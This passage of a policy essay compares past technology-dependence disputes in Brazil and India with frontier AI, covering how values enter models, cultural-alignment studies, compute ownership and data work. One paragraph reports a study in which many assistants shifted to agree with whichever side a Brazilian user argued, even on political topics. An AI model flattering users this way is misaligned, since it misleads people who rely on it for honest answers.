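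The timing of growth supports Mistree's argument. After the government loosened its controls in 1984, computer production rose from $66 million to $347 million in four years, and software exports rose from $17 million to $61 million. Most of those exports were still programs for IBM users, and large Indian organizations had kept importing IBM mainframes throughout. Much of the new hardware industry only assembled kits from Taiwan and Korea. One official study found that the kits cost more to import than finished computers would have.

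IBM began exploring business in India again in 1980, and CMC became its first customer there. Negandhi and Palia (1987), in *The Changing Multinational Corporation—A Nation State's Relationship*, link IBM's renewed interest to easier trade rules. In the early 1990s IBM returned through a 50-50 joint venture with Tata. This gave India something close to the ownership terms it had demanded in 1977, but about fourteen years later and after it had relaxed many of its other rules.

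### The code that nobody adopted

Developing countries also tried together to change the terms of technology transfer through the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), whose first head was Prebisch. Consultants to UNCTAD explained that governments objected to certain practices in technology contracts and blamed them on buyers' weak bargaining position or a lack of regulation. A typical example was a clause that forbade the buyer to export what it made. Several governments banned such clauses in national law, and from the 1970s they sought an international code.

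Developing countries wanted the code to be mandatory, while rich countries wanted it to be voluntary, if it existed at all, as the science-policy scholar Geoffrey Oldham recalls in the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago*. Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, wrote a draft to break the deadlock. In June 1985, after nearly a decade of talks, negotiators failed to reach agreement. The sticking point was whether key provisions would apply to transnational corporations, according to *Technology Code Negotiations Fail* (Raghavan, 1985). A report by UNCTAD (1995) repeated the conclusion of its 1992 conference that the conditions for full agreement "do not currently exist".

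Several countries still borrowed from the draft for their own laws, and companies reported consulting it during contract negotiations. But rich countries got the binding treaty they preferred, the TRIPS agreement of 1994, which requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents, including patents on medicines. It also lets a government license someone else to make a patented product without the owner's consent, and Brazil used this power in 2007.

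### Efavirenz

Brazil has guaranteed free HIV treatment since 1996, so its government is the main buyer of HIV drugs and bears the cost of high prices. It made some drugs in public laboratories, bought drugs centrally and threatened to override patents. Spending per patient fell by more than 73% between 1998 and 2004, while the number of patients grew two and a half times, according to *Modeling HIV/AIDS Drug Price Determinants in Brazil*. Threats to override patents are often enough to lower prices. In several countries, patent holders offered a discount just because the government announced that it might issue a compulsory licence, according to *The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19*.

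Merck, which held the patent on the HIV drug efavirenz, charged Brazil $580 per patient per year in 2006. *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* found that this was less than Merck charged similar middle-income countries, but more than generic versions cost. When negotiations failed in May 2007, Brazil issued a compulsory licence. Indian generic makers then supplied the drug for about 45 cents a pill, or roughly $165 a year, instead of $1.59 a pill. The government saved about $30 million annually, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*. At $415 saved per patient, that implies some 72,000 patients, which is plausible for a program that treated nearly 190,000 people in 2009.

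Indian companies could sell the drug because India had refused for decades, until 2005, to grant patents on medicines themselves. In 2001 one of these companies, Cipla, offered a three-drug HIV treatment for $350 a year, when the patented equivalent cost $10,000 to $15,000. India's resistance to foreign patents therefore gave Brazil its alternative supplier. Brazilian production mattered less at first, since in 2006 some of the generic HIV drugs that Brazil bought cost two to four times what other developing countries paid.

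The licence covered only one drug. Newer patented medicines had already pushed spending up from 2005, and *Antiretroviral drug expenditure, pricing and judicial demand* reports that treatment still cost around $1,700 per patient in 2007–09. This resembles Singer's point about new products, since Brazil could get an existing drug cheaply but still depended on other countries for new ones.

### Why some demands succeeded

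Whether a country had a credible alternative supplier explains most of the difference. Brazil could reject Merck's price because other factories made the same drug, and Data General's terms because Ferranti and Sycor would sell. India had CMC to maintain IBM's existing machines but no supplier to replace IBM's mainframes, so its large users kept buying them.

The successful demands also did not need consent from abroad. Brazilian officials could refuse an import licence, and the health ministry could buy a different pill. But the UNCTAD code needed the agreement of the governments whose companies it would restrain.

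Adler and Evans disagree about what the state itself contributed. Adler stresses ideas, and compares Brazil with Argentina, where the tire company FATE had skilled engineers and a computer project but dropped the project in 1975–76 for lack of government support. Brazil's officials believed in technological autonomy and had agencies through which to pursue it. But Argentina was also in political and economic chaos at the time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ideas very well.

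Evans puts more weight on how states work. He argues that effective states have a competent civil service that has close ties to business without being captured by it. South Korea, which tied credit to performance, came closest to this. By 1990 its chip output nearly equaled that of Germany, France and the United Kingdom combined. Brazil and India used more of their limited capacity to police imports and run state companies. But Korea also had the advantage that IBM didn't install a computer there until 1967 and never dominated the market as it did in Brazil.

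Trade retaliation mattered where a country sold a lot to the United States and had no treaty to rely on. In the computer dispute, Washington could threaten Brazil's unrelated shoe industry. It kept the case out of GATT partly because the agreement did not yet cover investment or intellectual property. By 2007, WTO rules explicitly allowed compulsory licenses, which gave Brazil a legal defense. That protection is narrow, and in July 2025 the United States opened another Section 301 investigation of Brazil, covering digital trade.

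### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Brazil's computer industry was already struggling to keep pace with foreign technology in the 1980s. In 1984, seven years after the minicomputer contest, officials had to approve foreign designs for a more powerful class of machine, and local developers abandoned projects they had begun without them. Frontier AI developers now release new models every few months, so a firm that licensed one generation and tried to build the next alone would fall behind much sooner than Brazil's computer makers did.

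AI services also reach users online, without passing through customs. India could set terms for IBM because the company had a branch, staff and machines in the country, whereas someone in Recife can use a model on a server in Virginia. Governments have some leverage over AI companies that sell subscriptions or open offices locally, but blocking a service also cuts off its users.

Cobra could turn to several smaller suppliers, but a government that rejects the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has few other sources of an equally capable model. Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to Indian generics, but the best of them are some months behind, whereas generic efavirenz is the same drug as Merck's. A compulsory licence would also achieve less for AI than it did for efavirenz. Brazil needed only legal permission to buy the generic drug, because Indian chemists could make it without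 Merck's help. The weights of a closed model are secret, so permission to copy them is useless unless the company hands them over.

These disputes were about price, ownership and skills. Brazil, for example, wanted the same pill for less money. Bank automation came closest to what governments now want from AI, because Brazilian engineers designed the systems around the way Brazilian banks worked. But they built on foreign components that they could not redesign, much as a local company today can build a product on a foreign model without changing the values its developer trained into it.

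## How do values get into a frontier model, and whose values do tests find there?

In practice, a model's values are patterns in which requests it refuses, what it recommends to people who ask for advice, which answers it ranks as better, and how it answers questions that divide people. This definition leaves aside whether a model has convictions of its own. With it, researchers can check the fourth prediction, that imported systems carry their makers' priorities, by asking a chatbot and people in São Paulo or Surabaya the same questions.

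### The points of entry

Developers begin by training a model to predict text, and views that are common in the text become more likely in the model's answers. Developers choose the text and the mix of languages, and they rarely publish either. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the training text for an Anthropic model of 2023 was English. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI has disclosed few details about its training data since GPT-3 in 2020. A government or university can publish more material in Hindi or Indonesian but can't make a company use it or give it more weight.

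In the next stage, post-training, developers shape how the model behaves. Human raters compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters choose. Anthropic's raters in 2023 were mostly North Americans working in English. Kenyan workers also label data for foreign developers, but whoever writes the instructions decides what counts as a good answer.

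*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that hiring raters in countries such as Brazil or India would help less than one might expect, because raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, and models write those answers. When the team drew four answers at a time from existing models, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values such as religious faith. An Indian rater who wanted a religious reply to a message about a bereavement would seldom have had one to choose. Telling a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. This change is simple, but only the organization that collects the ratings can make it.

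A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The company decides what goes in, but the text is public, so a Brazilian regulator or an Indian university can object to a particular rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as open to revision and lists public feedback among the reasons for past changes.

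Developers then use AI models to apply the document on a scale that human raters could not manage. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and these judgments replace part of the human feedback. The outcome depends on which model is the judge. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different judges could apply differently. Outsiders have almost no access to this step and can only test the resulting model.

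Finally, one model can behave differently in different products. A company can place a filter in front of it, add standing instructions that users never see, or store where a user lives. The company that builds the product makes many of these choices, and it may be a local business that a national regulator can reach. The model's developer still sets the limits, however. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes pilot projects to adapt its models to particular countries, but some rules in the Model Spec apply wherever OpenAI deploys a model, and local versions cannot change them.

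### How researchers score similarity

Most tests take questions from an international opinion survey and compare a model's answers with those of each country's respondents. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, from the Pew Research Center's global surveys and the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions about morals, religion and politics across much of the world. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each option and the share of a country's respondents who chose it. Their score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between these two sets of numbers, averaged over all the questions. A score of 1 means the two sets match exactly, and 0 means they do not overlap.

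Suppose a question has two options. The model gives them 80% and 20%, and a country's population splits 40% and 60%.

1. The average of the two distributions is 60% and 40%.
2. The model's divergence from that average is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4), or about 0.132. The population's is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4), or about 0.117.
3. The mean of the two divergences is about 0.125, and its square root, the distance, is about 0.35. The similarity is therefore about 0.65.

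A population that split 70/30 would score about 0.90 against the same model.

The score falls when a model answers more uniformly than the population does, even if it gives the majority's answer. If 60% of a population agrees with a claim and the model agrees every time, the similarity is only 0.51. The score also ignores the order of the options, so "agree" counts as no closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree". Some later studies use distances that take the order into account.

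By default, the Anthropic model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, even though its written principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The theory of center and periphery does not fit this result well, because it places the South American countries on the periphery, and culture seems to matter more here than income.

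Durmus and colleagues also translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers still were not closest to those of people who speak these languages. Asking the model how someone from a named country would respond did move its answers toward that country's, sometimes too far. About 31% of Russians and 31% of Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, but the model chose that option 74% of the time when it answered as a Russian.

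Tao and colleagues instead used a map that places each country by its answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and personal autonomy. The later version of their study compares five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, with 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Telling it to answer as a person from a given country cut its average distance from the countries from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer in 71% of cases, but moved it away from Finland, which it had closely matched without the instruction. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the experiment beyond OpenAI's models and finds that naming a culture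 still has a consistent effect.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) gathered people's ratings of models' replies instead of relying on existing surveys. Its 1,500 participants came from many countries, but all of them spoke English and did online piecework, and only the British and American samples matched a census. The dataset therefore cannot show what Indians or Brazilians in general want from a model.

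### Results for India, Brazil and Indonesia

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four recent models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. They measured the gap between each model's answer and the answers of people who took the survey in the same language and country. The gap started between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of it cannot close, because each model gave one answer to each question, while people in any population disagree. The table shows how much of the gap each kind of prompt closed, averaged over all the countries. Negative numbers mean the gap grew.

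| | Question in the local language | User also names their country | Model predicts how a local would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.034 |

Writing in the local language made almost no difference on average, so a user in Delhi shouldn't expect Indian answers just because they type in Hindi. Asking for a prediction closed about a fifth of GPT-5.4's gap. The improvement for India was above average with both GPT-5.4 (0.093) and Gemini (0.108). The models can thus come closer to Indian opinion than they do by default, which suggests that part of the problem is how developers set the default rather than missing information. The improvement came mainly from questions about religion, gender and work. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated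 how much Indians trust their institutions. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) also reports relatively good results for India. Five of the eight flagship models told to answer as Indians reached a strong or moderate match, while none reached a strong match with China, where two of the eight were made.

Advice may matter more to users than survey answers do. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). Advice to Americans scored 4.2 and advice to Brazilians about 4.1, while advice to Indians averaged about 3.0. Using Hindi, with no mention of India, was enough to lower the score to 3.15. This contrasts with the survey results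 above, perhaps because advice leaves a model more room to adapt.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models are more individualist than the people they advise, by 0.82 points for India. The gap for Brazil, calculated from the published scores, is slightly larger, at about 0.89. But the size of these gaps depends on converting survey answers to the same five-point scale, and the conversion looks doubtful. It gives India exactly 1.00 on women's careers, which on an absolute scale would mean that every Indian respondent gave the most extreme answer. The comparisons between languages and countries are more reliable, though they rest on only ten dilemmas and machine translation.

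*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding study that covers Brazilian politics. It tested 13 assistants in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, with another AI model playing the user. In one version the user asked for the assistant's opinion, and in the other the user argued a side without asking. When asked for an opinion, seven of the nine large models opposed an amnesty for former president Jair Bolsonaro over the January 8, 2023 attacks in Brasília, but only three did so consistently when the user argued. The median assistant sided with whichever position the user held on 50% of topics when asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued.

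This makes it harder to say whose values such a model has, since many of its positions depend on who is talking to it. The tendency also doesn't follow the developer's country. The two assistants that resisted it best were the American Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2. Most of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company whose models were in the test. They had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the company's larger model gave way to the user on 92% of topics in the debates, one of the worst results.

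*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan et al., 2026) is the largest test for Indonesia. Its researchers used an AI model to turn a year of Indonesian news into 1,834 dilemmas, each with four possible decisions, and native speakers checked them. In all, 185 Indonesians answered the dilemmas, five to each. A model's score is the average share of those five who chose the same option as the model. GPT-5.4 scored highest of 50 models, at 0.515, while always choosing the most popular option would have scored 0.616. The models did worst on dilemmas about religion and national unity. Telling them to answer as Indonesians guided by Pancasila, the country's five founding principles, lowered most scores slightly, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.42 to 0.50.

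Supryadi and colleagues call this a substantial misalignment with Indonesian preferences, but the Indonesian respondents did not agree much with each other either. Their agreement was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. With four options, that implies that two Indonesians chose the same answer roughly 40% of the time, so the best models agreed with the respondents more often than the respondents agreed with one another. This is partly because a model that reliably picks popular options will match other people's answers more often than most individuals do. And because no Americans answered comparable questions, the study cannot show that the models suit Indonesians less well than they suit Americans.

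### Do the measures hold up?

Tao and colleagues warned that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary use, and the Brazilian experiment supports that warning. Depending on the assistant, between 24% and 74% of topics fell into a different category when the user argued instead of asking. The broad lean toward individualism and secular values does appear outside surveys, however. When Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models 60 everyday prompts in English, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, nearly all the open-ended answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Jeripity Venkata found an exception in advice about work, where the models told people to defer to a manager more than the local surveys would suggest.

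Random variation and prompt wording add further uncertainty. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map experiment with twelve models and 30 versions of each prompt. For 42% of model-question pairs, variation from chance and wording exceeded the differences between models. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. This weakens any claim that one company's model is more Western than another's. It weakens the general finding less, because every model they could place on the map, including Chinese ones, still landed in its self-expression half. They asked all their questions in English, though, and most of their models were small or old.

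Some models also decline to answer. One of Meta's Llama models would not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among the best at separating countries on the map. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Gemini refused more often in Arabic and, to a lesser extent, in Russian and Hindi. A similarity score that excludes refusals leaves out one of the behaviors people most want to know about.

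Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose between answers that reflected different values. In each country the choices centered on balanced answers but spread widely to both sides, a variation that national averages hide. The models' English answers covered the preferences of only 41% of the people. In Portuguese the models leaned the same way as in English but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

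The people least suited by the default answers therefore live in both the United States and India. This complicates the fourth prediction, which compares countries, because a model can reflect the outlook of a particular kind of American and also suit an Indian with a similar outlook very well. A government that demands a model reflect national values would also have to choose which of its citizens' values to count.

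Surveys also go out of date. The latest wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) distinguishes placing a country correctly at its last survey from following the direction and speed of its change, and a model could do the first well and the second badly.

### Asking the public

Developers can also ask people directly how a model should behave and change its specification to match. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models. People in middle-income countries had no part in the process.

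The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, repeated surveys in which about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI. The surveys cover far more countries than the American exercise, but the organization controls no model, so developers are free to ignore the answers.

OpenAI can change the rules its models are meant to follow, and it has compared those rules with the preferences of people in several countries. In early 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and the company published a fuller study that August. The roughly 1,000 participants in the August study lived in 19 countries, including India, Kenya, South Africa and Mexico, and about a third lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose prompts on sensitive subjects, and each participant ranked four possible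 answers to between 5 and 20 of them. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If participants in India and Kenya agreed as often as those in the United States, that would count against the fourth prediction. But OpenAI reported agreement by section of the Model Spec, not by country, and people who read English and take online surveys probably differ from other people in their countries.

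Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company revised its guidelines on political content. It rejected other proposals, and gave mass political persuasion as an example of a risk people miss when they judge one answer at a time. OpenAI did not check the final wording with the participants.

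## Which parts of AI production do these countries control?

The companies that decide how AI models answer also control most of what is needed to build them. They have the capital, and they own or rent the chips and data centers. Electricity and data work are partial exceptions, because governments have a say over the grid and many data workers live in poorer countries. Brazil, India and Indonesia control different parts of AI production, but a part helps them in negotiations only if they could withhold it and doing so would hurt the other side.

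### Where the machines stand, who runs them and who made the chips

Governments often use "compute sovereignty" to mean having AI chips inside their borders. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, splits the idea into three levels.

1. **Territory:** how much AI compute stands in the country.
2. **Operator:** the nationality of the companies that own the data centers.
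3. **Chip vendor:** the nationality of the companies whose chips do the work.

Nine leading American, Chinese and European providers hold about 70% of the global market for public cloud computing, which anybody can rent. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centers, and 132 of these, spread across 33 countries, had AI chips. In 24 of those countries the chips were good enough to train models, and in the other nine they could only run models that were already trained. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

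Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions that their own companies ran. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, an American company that relies on factories in Taiwan. The Indian government's Digital India site describes GPUs as "primarily manufactured in one country".

The census leaves out smaller local cloud companies, which matters a good deal for India. As the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains, it also records which chips a site offers but not how many, so a site with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 100,000.

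Many rich countries also lack compute. In a 2023 pilot of the method, which covered six cloud companies, the OECD found that 13 of its 38 members hosted chips suitable for training models and four more hosted chips for running them. It found none in the other 21, most of them rich. This supports Lall's objection that dependence on foreign technology is not peculiar to poor countries.

Location matters partly because a government can regulate what happens on its own soil. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, describe the hope that states hosting AI compute could use it to enforce rules on AI. But a state also has authority over its own companies abroad. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the US CLOUD Act makes American providers disclose data they control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law requires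 Chinese firms to assist state intelligence work. A data center in São Paulo with an American operator is therefore subject to both Brazilian and US law.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects with a stated AI purpose, the American share of investment was 56%. Domestic companies accounted for 11% of investment overall and 19% for AI projects. The true domestic share could be much higher, because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and their data end in 2024.

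### Chips

None of the three countries makes the processors that train frontier models. India is spending the most to enter the chip industry. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that a minister told parliament in August 2026 that the government had approved twelve semiconductor projects worth 1.64 trillion rupees, three of which had begun commercial production. Business Today's *Semicon 2.0 notified* (2026) reports that India opened a second program the same month, worth 1.27 trillion rupees, that also covers chip design, equipment and materials. Each sum is more than ten times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. But Tata's planned factory in Gujarat, the country's largest, will use processes of 28 nanometers and above, several generations behind those used to make Nvidia's AI chips.

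Brazil has a small state chip company, Ceitec, known for electronic tags for cattle. The government ordered it closed in 2020, but the next government revived it. The German company Infineon assembles and tests chips on the Indonesian island of Batam, and it owns the designs and the profits.

### India's subsidised chips

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, about $1.25 billion when the cabinet approved it in March 2024. Private cloud companies buy most of the chips the mission advertises, the mission approves users, and the government pays part of the bill, reportedly about 40%. Fourteen companies have won bids to supply chips, including Tata Communications, Yotta and Jio, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The machines are therefore in India and mostly belong to Indian companies,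 which puts India ahead of most countries at the operator level.

The IndiaAI Mission had signed up 38,231 GPUs by March 2026 and offered them at an average of about 65 rupees an hour, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The most important chips for training cost more. veda.ng, a small analysis site, cites government tender prices from May 2025 of 134 to 153 rupees an hour for Nvidia's H100, the main chip used for AI training in 2023 and 2024, and 323 rupees for the newer B200.

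Most of these chips are not in use. By one count, which veda.ng credits to an IndiaAI letter reported in the Economic Times, companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the mission had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to slow allocation, long deployment times and customers short of money. In October 2026 an official told Business Standard that India lacked enough demand for GPUs and that the government had agreed to let the companies sell capacity abroad at commercial rates.

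Could India train a frontier model on these chips? The time needed is

time = operations / (chips × speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 38,000 such chips perform 1.52 × 10^19 operations a second, so they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 6.6 million seconds, or 76 days. The March count of 38,231 hardly changes the result, but other assumptions change it a lot.

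| Chips | Operations | Days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 38,231 (all those signed up) | 10^26 | 76 |
| 7,418 (those in use) | 10^26 | 390 |
| 4,096 (largest grant described below) | 10^26 | 706 |
| 38,231 | 5 × 10^26 | 378 |

The last row uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Hawkins and colleagues cite research that estimated that the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that pace, a model released a year after Grok 4 would need four times as many operations to train, and the Indian chips would take more than four years to perform them.

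Even the 76-day estimate assumes that all the mission's chips form one cluster, but they are spread across the data centers of more than a dozen companies. During training, chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. The mission's chips also come from several makers, and some are much slower than an H100. The largest grant for which figures are available went to Sarvam, an Indian start-up, which reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, enough for about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the Californian threshold. The government reportedly paid 987 million rupees of the 2.47 billion rupee bill, and it may convert this subsidy into a stake of 1 to 2% in Sarvam.

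The mission's ordinary grants are much smaller. ANI reports 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, which the full set of chips could deliver in ten days. This total must exclude the grants for large models, since Sarvam's alone comes to about 18 million hours. Grants of this size can be useful to universities and start-ups that adapt existing models.

The second prediction, that local capacity grows on the center's terms, gets mixed support here. If the United States stopped selling chips to India, the chips already there would keep running, whereas an American cloud company could cut off its customers at once. But India could not replace the chips as they aged, so owning them would protect it for only a few years.

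### Whose data centers, and whose money?

IndiaAI is small beside the private investment around it. *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 Rhodium Group report by Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon, puts new commitments to Indian data centers at more than $300 billion in a single year. Richardson and colleagues' whole dataset, covering 123 countries, totals $360 billion. Data center commitments often shrink before they become spending, but Rhodium expects India's operating capacity to at least triple in three years.

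Rhodium also found that India is building compute faster than it can use it. Indian demand lags even at subsidised prices, so the new centers will mainly serve the foreign customers of global cloud companies. India's tax policy encourages this. *India woos global tech, bets big on AI data centers* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the government has given foreign technology companies a two-decade tax break on services they sell from Indian data centers to customers overseas, but not on services to Indian clients. The result fits the pattern Prebisch described, since India provides the land and power while the chips, customers and much of the revenue are foreign.

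Brazil attached more conditions. Its AI plan of July 2024 budgeted 23 billion reais for 2024–28, about $4 billion at the time, including loans from existing public funds. About 14 billion reais was for innovation in business and 5.8 billion for infrastructure and AI development, including a supercomputer that the government hoped would rank among the world's five most powerful. In September 2025 the government added a tax scheme called Redata, which suspended federal taxes on data center equipment. In return, operators had to reserve 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market, invest 2% of the value of their tax-free purchases in research in Brazil, and use clean energy.

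Under Redata, as under the old computer policy, the state uses its control of imports to obtain something in return, but the terms are far milder. Companies do not have to share designs or take Brazilian partners. The government issued Redata as a provisional measure, which expires unless Congress turns it into law, and it lapsed in February 2026 while a replacement bill was still before the Senate. Companies had meanwhile announced large projects, including a data center for TikTok in the northeastern state of Ceará, which the company valued at more than 200 billion reais. The data center is in an export zone and would serve a foreign-owned platform.

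Malaysia has attracted more cloud investment than Indonesia, a much larger country. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle announced about $17 billion for Malaysia in 2024, some of it spread over more than a decade. Microsoft committed $1.7 billion to Indonesia that year. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, also planned an AI hub in Malaysia. Much of the construction there is in Johor, next to Singapore, which is short of land and power.

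Indonesia's best-known local AI venture also has foreign suppliers and owners. Indosat, a telecoms company, rents out Nvidia chips and markets the service as sovereign AI, but a joint venture of Qatari and Hong Kong companies owns about two-thirds of Indosat. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now all sell "sovereign" packages to governments. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these packages can increase control over infrastructure and data but often only change the form of dependence.

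The first prediction, that high-value activities stay at the center while use spreads, has held up well so far. Data centers are spreading quickly, but ownership of the chips and models is not. The exceptions are Indian cloud companies, which own substantial assets, but most of their customers could get everything except the subsidy elsewhere.

### Does hosting bring bargaining power?

Countries that host AI compute have less leverage than oil producers had. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas a cloud company needs land, power and a network connection, which dozens of countries can offer. Lehdonvirta has compared host countries with oil producers, whose control of a vital resource gave them outsized influence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) also draws lessons for AI from the struggle over sovereign oil.

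In 1971, the American economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power over mines and oilfields shifts over time. A company can demand generous terms before it invests, but it cannot take the mine away afterwards, so the host country can raise taxes. Data centers only partly fit this pattern. The building stays where it is, but the chips inside are the largest cost and are out of date within a few years, so the company must repeatedly decide whether to reinvest and can threaten not to. It can also move much of its work to another country over the network.

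Host countries still have some advantages for now. Rhodium reports that demand for compute in the United States exceeds capacity, so leaving India would be costly for American companies. It expects India to ask for reliable access to frontier models and stable tariffs in return for siding with the United States. India has already granted the tax break but has not yet secured either.

Governments have the most say over electricity. India produces power cheaply, and wholesale prices fell 16% in 2025 as solar capacity grew. But surcharges and transmission costs inflate the rates industrial users pay, and in the second quarter of 2026 the grid could not carry 11% of the country's solar output. Data centers also need steadier, more expensive power because they run all night. Indian states control much of what the centers need, and they granted concessions in exchange for jobs that Rhodium thinks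 the industry cannot deliver. Rhodium therefore considers the states the most likely to revise the terms.

Brazil has plenty of hydro, wind and solar power, which gives companies with climate targets a reason to build data centers there. Indonesia is less attractive to those companies because it relies mainly on coal, but a state company, PLN, runs nearly the whole grid, which gives the government a veto over large projects. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes compute as the part of sovereign AI with the heaviest physical footprint. The host country bears that burden regardless of who owns the machines.

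Host governments can refuse data centers. Over several months in 2024, authorities in the Malaysian state of Johor rejected nearly 30% of data center applications, mostly to protect water and power supplies. They wanted better data centers and did not try to influence the models that run in them. It would be much harder to enforce a rule about how a chatbot answers religious questions by threatening to withhold power, because the company could serve the same users from Singapore.

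The third prediction is that domestic groups that gain from dependence will defend it. The Indian evidence supports this, but it is limited. The cloud companies in the IndiaAI Mission asked for permission to sell abroad, and India's IT services industry earns money by installing American AI for businesses worldwide. The evidence would be stronger if either group had rejected a workable local alternative, but neither has. Rhodium also expects opposition from communities near the data centers, and mentions that data localization measures, partly intended to create domestic demand, could strain relations with American companies.

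### Data work

Data annotation is the part of AI production that middle-income countries most clearly export. Workers label images, rank answers and mark harmful text, usually through an outsourcing company or an online platform. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an outsourcing company, $12.50 an hour for labeling in Kenya, while the workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour. They read descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter, and some reported lasting distress.

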